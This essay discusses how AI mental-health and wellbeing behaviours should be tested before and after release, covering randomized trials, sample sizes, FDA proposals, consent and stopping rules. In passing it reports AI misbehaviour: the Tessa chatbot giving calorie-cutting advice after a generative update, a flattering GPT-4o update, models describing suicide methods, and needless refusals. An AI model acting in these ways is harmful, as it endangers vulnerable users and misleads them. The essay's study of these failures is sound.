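In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences publication *AI and Mental Health Care*, the psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman argues that AI should meet the same standards as any other health intervention, including checks for whether it provokes suicide or psychosis or worsens depression. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team at Dartmouth built the therapy chatbot Therabot, considers randomized trials the best test of both safety and benefit.

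One reason to require evidence before release is that sensible people have often been wrong about what helps. Cabot's counselors, Mitchell's debriefers and Simon's outreach team all had good reasons to expect their help to work. Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford, also argues that a new technology is easiest to control before anyone knows what harm it does, and that by the time the harm is clear, many people have a stake in keeping it. He would therefore allow risky new technologies outside research only after someone has proved them safe and effective. Testing also becomes harder once a behavior is widespread. If every assistant gives a hotline number, a company that withholds it from a comparison group looks negligent.

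Under this rule, no employer could have offered debriefing in 1983 without a trial. If debriefing really increased symptoms by a quarter of a standard deviation, as the Cochrane reviewers found after 6 to 13 months, a trial with about 230 people per group would probably have detected it. Employers would then have spent their money on something else, and people who found the sessions comforting would have gone without them.

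Requiring proof before use is harder with an assistant than with a drug. A doctor can decline to prescribe an untested drug, but an assistant has to respond in some way when a user mentions suicide. A referral, a refusal and a long conversation are all largely untested. Requiring proof only for new behaviors keeps the assistant's current behavior in place, even if a new one would be better.

### Release now

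Suppose a new safeguard would spare 15 users per million from serious harm each week. If developers delayed its release for 18 months, as long as the outreach trial followed patients, about 1,170 users per million would suffer serious harm that the safeguard would have prevented. People who favor early release can also point to Transluce's finding that newer models direct users to human support much more often than GPT-4o did. Developers made those improvements without waiting for long trials. They also shouldn't wait for a trial before stopping a model from describing suicide methods.

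Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI made a related argument to a committee that advises the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), Hull said that people are turning to generative AI because their needs are unmet, and that well-designed wellness products can help them at low risk. Slingshot sells a wellness product, so it has an interest in light regulation.

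Alison Darcy, who founded the company behind the chatbot Woebot, makes a less self-serving argument in the Academy's publication. She favors safety governance but warns that when it is too slow and expensive, developers may be tempted to act as if nobody regulated them. An outside physician chaired Woebot's own safety committee, which included a biostatistician and had a 24-hour deadline for reporting serious events.

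Darcy also reports that more than 1.5 million people used Woebot and that the company detected no serious adverse events. This is weak evidence of safety. At roughly the US suicide rate of 14 per 100,000 a year, about 200 people in a group that size would die by suicide within a year whether or not they used a chatbot. The company's monitoring therefore probably missed most of what happened to users.

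Employers introduced debriefing immediately. Given what they knew in 1983, offering it was reasonable. But urgency can't justify making it compulsory, as some police forces did, or going more than a decade without a good trial. The strongest objection to early release is that a company that already has a plausible safeguard has little reason to find out whether it works.

### Release in randomized stages

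A company could test a new behavior on written conversations and then give it to a randomly chosen 1% of users. If they fared no worse than everyone else, the company could expand the release to 10% and then to half, and keep a small comparison group for months afterward. Software companies already release updates gradually to catch crashes. To test a wellbeing behavior, they would have to choose users at random and measure their health as well as their clicks.

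Police forces could have introduced debriefing this way. A force that was still training debriefers couldn't offer a session to every officer after a shooting, so it could have drawn lots to decide who got one. Several forces together might have found the 460 or so officers they needed within a few years, and half of those officers would have received the help that everyone expected to work.

Whether a staged release is worth the delay depends on how uncertain the company is that the safeguard works. Suppose a safeguard has a 60% chance of preventing 15 serious harms a week per million users and a 40% chance of causing 15. Releasing it to everyone prevents 3 a week on average (0.6 × 15 − 0.4 × 15). Releasing it to half prevents 1.5, so a 78-week trial prevents 117 fewer harms per million users than a full release would. But if the trial shows whether the safeguard works, the company can keep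 it only if it does, which prevents 9 harms a week on average. That is 6 more than a full release without a trial, so the trial makes up the difference about 20 weeks after it ends.

If the company is 95% sure that the safeguard works, the same calculation gives a break-even time of more than 13 years. A trial is therefore worth running for a new coping exercise, but not for a rule against describing suicide methods. The calculation assumes that the trial's result is correct and still applies to the next model.

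Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen told the FDA's committee that the agency too often approves products first and evaluates their problems later. A company that releases a model in stages can repeat that mistake if it measures the wrong thing, as OpenAI did when it tested its April 2025 GPT-4o update on a small group of users.

### What existing standards demand on harm

Researchers and health agencies have written standards of evidence, but few require much evidence about harm. *Standards of Evidence for Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science* (Gottfredson, Cook and colleagues, 2015) gives the Society for Prevention Research's requirements for showing that a program works. They include a control group, preferably randomly assigned, and at least one long-term follow-up. If participants might give the answers they think the staff want, someone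 other than the staff must collect at least one measure. The society considers it desirable to measure harm caused by the program, but doesn't require it.

This is odd, because the society's 2005 standards required at least two rigorous trials with consistent benefits and no serious harm from the intervention, according to *The efficacy-effectiveness distinction in trials of alcohol brief intervention*. Researchers who haven't measured harm can't know whether they have met the requirement about harm.

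Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has an evidence framework for digital products that the health service might buy. Under this framework, a product that treats a condition needs stronger evidence than one that only gives information. Products should also comply with clinical safety standards, protect vulnerable users and have a plan to track performance over time. This is closer to what an assistant needs, but people can download a general assistant at home without going through the health service's buyers.

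*CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration* (Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues, 2023) presents a checklist for reporting harms in trials. It replaced a 2004 version that researchers had applied inconsistently, modifying 13 items and adding three. Under it, authors should state what harms they looked for, define those outcomes in advance and explain how they found any others. If McCord had worked under such rules, readers would know which of the seven bad outcomes in the Cambridge-Somerville study she had expected and which she found through a long search.

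Many trials fall short of the checklist. *Assessment of Harms Reporting Quality in Randomized Controlled Trials of Aesthetic Rhinoplasty* found that only 14 of 58 trials of nose surgery had adequately defined their outcomes for both benefit and harm in advance. In *Side-effects of mdma-assisted psychotherapy*, three of eight trials had done so, and the median trial met half of the checklist's recommendations. CONSORT also covers only how researchers report a trial and doesn't require a company to run one.

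The READI criteria were written for AI in mental health care and cover safety, privacy, equity, engagement, effectiveness and implementation. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas BN, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Gaus and colleagues that applied them to 114 studies of tools for clients. On average the studies met 1.3 of the 12 criteria, and a third met none. Only 18% had a protocol for detecting acute risk such as self-harm, and 16% screened for harmful replies.

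A low score can mean that researchers didn't report a precaution, or that they were testing an early prototype that didn't need it yet. Even so, a company can't defend a behavior by citing many studies if most of them didn't test for harm.

### The FDA's position

According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight*, the FDA had not authorized any AI chatbot for mental health as of November 2026. The FDA's rules depend on what a company says its product is for. According to the law firm Venable (2025), general wellness apps, such as those that give motivational tips, fall outside the legal definition of a medical device. The chair of the FDA's advisory committee opened its November 2025 meeting by excluding widely available generative AI tools from the discussion. A company may therefore need to run a trial for a chatbot it sells as a depression treatment, but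 not for a general assistant that comforts far more depressed people.

For a prescription chatbot that treats depression, the committee wanted a better comparison than a waiting list and few restrictions on who could take part. It also wanted researchers to measure everyday functioning and how often the chatbot missed signs of danger. It thought clinicians should supervise the early stages. The committee considered over-the-counter versions much riskier than the prescription one, and use by children much riskier than use by adults.

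In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes a proposed risk scale with two axes: how independently the software acts (from offering information to acting alone) and how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong answer. *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) notes that tools for patients may need tighter controls, because patients are less able than clinicians to spot an error.

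The FDA would start with benchmarking, or standard tests of knowledge and safety. "Clinical confirmation" would follow, and could range from running the software on old patient records to studying new patients. Researchers can use old records to check whether the software would have recognized a suicidal patient, but not whether its reply would have helped. Only a study that follows patients alongside a comparison group could have detected the harm from the skills program.

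The paper also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterward. Lenz points out that the FDA has endorsed this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* stresses that it is not even draft guidance and doesn't set out what evidence companies will need. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency received hundreds of comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but warns that a framework that is too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools.

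The FDA is already trying early release on a small scale. Under its *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, selected companies can offer some Medicare patients devices that the FDA hasn't authorized, while collecting data on how the patients do. The pilot covers conditions including depression and anxiety, but excludes devices that could pose a serious risk. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot* reports that one participant offers 20-minute phone therapy sessions with an AI voice while a clinician remains responsible for each patient. The FDA asks companies for performance goals and an analysis plan, but its description of the pilot doesn't require a randomized comparison group, so the products may look better than they are.

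### How many people a trial needs

Researchers often aim for 80% power, which means accepting a one in five chance of missing a real effect. For an event such as self-harm, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the event rates in the two groups, and 7.85 comes from combining 80% power with the usual 5% significance threshold. For a rise from 3.1% to 4.0%, about the increase in the outreach trial, the top of the fraction is 0.030 + 0.038 and the bottom is 0.009 squared, so n is about 6,600. For a questionnaire score, the formula is n = 15.7 / d², where d is the standardized difference.

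| What the trial should detect | People in each group |
|---|---|
| Event rate rises from 3.1% to 4.0% | about 6,600 |
| Event rate rises from 0.10% to 0.13% | about 200,000 |
| Average scores differ by 0.1 standard deviations | about 1,570 |

The first two rows both show an increase of about 30%, but detecting it for the rarer event takes 30 times as many people. Smaller effects also take more people to detect. A rise from 3.1% to 3.55%, half the difference in the first row, would take about 25,000 people in each group.

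Even the outreach trial was a little small. Simon and Shortreed planned for 19,500 patients on the assumption that 3.75% would harm themselves, but the actual rate was lower. With the stricter significance threshold the team used, the trial needed about 8,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3.1% to 4.0%, but it had only about 6,200 in each.

A small laboratory can't run such trials. At $20 per participant, the three trials in the table would cost about $63,000 for the questionnaire, $264,000 for the more common event and $8 million for the rare one, before staff costs. The Therabot trial had 210 participants, enough to detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. A trial of that size can show a substantial benefit, but it is far too small to show whether one user in a thousand is harmed.

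By contrast, a company with 100 million weekly users would have about 150,000 who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, at OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.15%. If one in ten agreed to take part and let researchers see their health records, the company would have 15,000 people, enough for two groups of 6,600. It could also find 400,000 ordinary users for the rare-event trial by recruiting one user in 250. Large companies therefore can't claim that harm is too rare to measure, though a small developer often can.

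With a million people in each group, a trial could detect a difference of 0.004 standard deviations, which is too small for anyone to notice, so the company should decide beforehand what size of effect would matter. It should also set the largest increase in harm it would accept, because failing to find a significant increase does not prove the behavior is safe. If a new behavior truly had no effect on a self-harm rate of 3.1%, a trial with about 5,800 people in each group would have an 80% chance of ruling out a rise to 4.0%.

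### Tessa and the expiry of evidence

Tessa was a chatbot that taught people at risk of an eating disorder to worry less about their weight and shape. In 2022, Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft and her colleagues published a randomized trial of Tessa with 700 women at high risk. Women who used Tessa had fewer weight and shape concerns after three and six months than women on a waiting list, by about 0.2 standard deviations. The effect was small, but few wellbeing behaviors have evidence this good.

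The researchers tested Tessa when it was a program that followed written scripts. Cass, the company that ran it, later added a feature that used generative AI to answer questions. In May 2023 the activist Sharon Maxwell reported that Tessa had advised her to lose one to two pounds a week, eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day and weigh herself regularly. The National Eating Disorders Association, which offered Tessa on its website, removed the program within days. The association said it had not known about the change, while Cass said its contract allowed the change.

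Anthropic now instructs Claude in its prompt not to give this kind of advice to people with signs of disordered eating. Nobody has established how many people received it from Tessa or whether it made them ill. But the trial gave no evidence that the new version was safe, because the women in the trial used a chatbot that could not write its own answers.

Evidence about a chatbot stops applying when the version people use no longer resembles the version researchers tested. Correcting a spelling mistake in Tessa's scripts wouldn't have mattered, but replacing scripts with generated text did. Developers update assistants built on language models every few months, and most of those changes fall somewhere between these two examples.

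The FDA lets device makers describe future changes to a product and get them approved together with it. In slides for its meeting on mental health, the FDA (2025) asked how specific such a plan could be for generative AI. A company can say it will update its model, but it may not know how the update will change the model's replies.

A practical rule would be to repeat the written tests after every update and repeat the trial when the assistant's behavior changes noticeably. If a trial found that one offer of a hotline was safe, an update that leads the assistant to offer it three times would need new evidence. The same would apply if the company started offering an adult product to teenagers. This rule wouldn't catch everything, since a new model could give the same advice in a way that affects people differently. In the Tessa case, asking the new version for help losing weight could have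 revealed the problem with much less work than a trial.

### A four-week trial with ChatGPT

In 2025 researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab reported a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Participants answered questions before and after the trial about loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

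The voice versions at first seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. That pattern may simply reflect who chose to use ChatGPT more.

The trial matters more for showing that a company can run one at all. OpenAI and its academic partners randomly assigned people to different versions of a widely used product and measured the effects on them instead of evaluating the replies. The trial took a month, and most models are in use for much longer. A similar trial could compare warm replies with neutral ones, or offering a hotline once with offering it several times.

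The 981-person trial was too small and too short to settle most safety questions. With about 327 people for each way of talking to ChatGPT, it could reliably detect only average differences of about 0.22 standard deviations or more. By OpenAI's estimate, one or two of the participants would show signs of suicidal planning in a typical week. Every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial couldn't show whether they would have been better off without it.

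### Consent

The people in the ChatGPT trial agreed to take part. Companies usually don't ask for consent when they test a new hotline message on live users, and US federal consent rules generally don't apply to research that a company funds itself. Companies also don't normally ask users before changing a message for everyone. It would be strange to require consent for giving a new message to half of the users but not for giving it to all of them, since only the first would show whether the message does harm.

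But this argument doesn't justify every test. Users who share suicidal thoughts haven't agreed to let a company look up whether they later went to hospital. A reasonable compromise is to require less consent when a trial adds little risk. If a trial compares two versions of a message that experts consider equally good, a public notice and an easy way to opt out may be enough. Following users through health records should require their explicit agreement. No company should create a comparison group by withholding help that someone clearly needs.

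The timing of the request also matters, because someone in crisis can't properly consider a consent form, and asking would change the conversation. A company could invite users in a calm moment to join a long-term study of its wellbeing features, and randomly assign only those who accept. These volunteers may be steadier or more trusting than other users, so the results might not apply to everyone. The outreach team avoided that problem by not asking first, but could do so only because an ethics board had judged the risk minimal.

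The TEMPO pilot shows how consent can weaken when regulators want quick evidence. The FDA may agree not to enforce its own requirements for informed consent and ethics review. Patients must still give "enhanced consent" under the payment program linked to the pilot, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA opens a CMS-linked side door*. They must be told that the device is part of an FDA pilot and that the agency will receive some of their data.

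### Stopping rules and access to data

Researchers need to set a trial's stopping rules before it begins, because people who watch results come in are tempted to stop when they like what they see. Repeated checks also make false positives more likely. If a behavior has no effect and the researchers check five times at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one significant result is about 14%.

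Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms but make real harm slower to detect. In a trial with 6,600 people in each group, a rise from 3.1% to 4.0% would mean about 205 cases in one group and 264 in the other by the end. A quarter of the way through, the counts might be 51 and 66. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six. A safety board using the usual threshold would let the trial continue, but stopping for every such gap would end many harmless trials.

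Stopping the trial for harm should therefore require less evidence than declaring success. The board can also pause new enrollment, rather than end the trial, while it checks for errors. Its members shouldn't work for the company, and they should see data on everyone assigned to each group, including people who stopped using the product.

Outsiders also need enough access to check the results. At the FDA meeting, two speakers from MIT asked the agency to require a technical connection through which independent researchers could test mental health models with simulated crises. Jacobson thought developers should do the continuous testing and the FDA should audit how they do it. Both would help, but neither provides data on what happened to users. Other speakers proposed a national registry of long-term outcomes, which could provide that data.

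Independent researchers should get a trial's random assignments, outcomes and dropout numbers, with names removed. They don't need to read private conversations to check whether more people in one group harmed themselves. A company should also register each trial before it starts and commit to publishing the results. Otherwise, it could run ten trials and announce only the two that went well.

### A graded proposal

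The psychiatrist Daniel Barron argues in the Academy's publication that regulators should judge an AI tool by its particular task and what happens if it fails. The proposal below applies that idea to wellbeing behaviors. It combines the three positions and the standards above, and no regulator has adopted it.

| Behavior | Evidence before release | Evidence after release |
|---|---|---|
| Fix for a clear danger, such as a model that describes suicide methods | Written tests showing that the fix works | Checks for needless refusals |
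| Low-risk and easy to undo, such as the wording of a break reminder | Written tests | Random comparison of versions, with a short survey |
| Could slowly affect mood, relationships or willingness to seek help, such as a warmer personality | Randomized trial lasting weeks, with about 1,600 people in each group | Staged release with follow-up for several months |
| Aimed at people at risk of serious harm, such as a coping exercise for suicidal users | Small supervised trial with volunteers at risk | Randomized release with self-harm as an outcome and an independent safety board |

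A company should choose the starting row by severity, then move a behavior down the table if its effects are hard to undo or reach a very large number of people. Reversing a system prompt, which can take an hour, doesn't easily restore a user's willingness to confide in a doctor. A harm to one user in 10,000 affects 10 people in a product with 100,000 users and 10,000 people in one with 100 million. The FDA's two axes, as Lenz describes them, don't include the number of users.

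Under this scheme, OpenAI would still have withdrawn its flattering GPT-4o update within days. Simon's team would first have tested the four skills in a small study and, if the skills had seemed to help, would then have run the large trial much as it did.

The most serious objection is that companies would have to judge severity before they have the evidence. Breathing exercises look harmless, so a developer could easily put them in the second row. The table partly guards against this by classifying behaviors according to who will receive the help rather than how gentle it seems, so anything aimed at suicidal users goes in the last row. But the table gives no protection when a behavior meant for everyone does most of its harm to a vulnerable minority nobody thought of.

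Small developers could also object that only the largest companies can afford what the last row requires. They could pool their users in a joint trial, or rely on a public trial of a behavior that many assistants share. But nobody knows how well a result from one assistant applies to another. Exempting small developers entirely would be hard to justify to their users, who face the same risk from a bad behavior as anyone else.

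Finally, the scheme could discourage companies from adding safeguards. If adding a hotline message requires a trial but leaving it out doesn't, a cautious company will leave it out. The rules should therefore apply equally to removing a safeguard and to keeping an old one that nobody has tested. That would be much harder to enforce, because a company that changes nothing has no release for a regulator to review.
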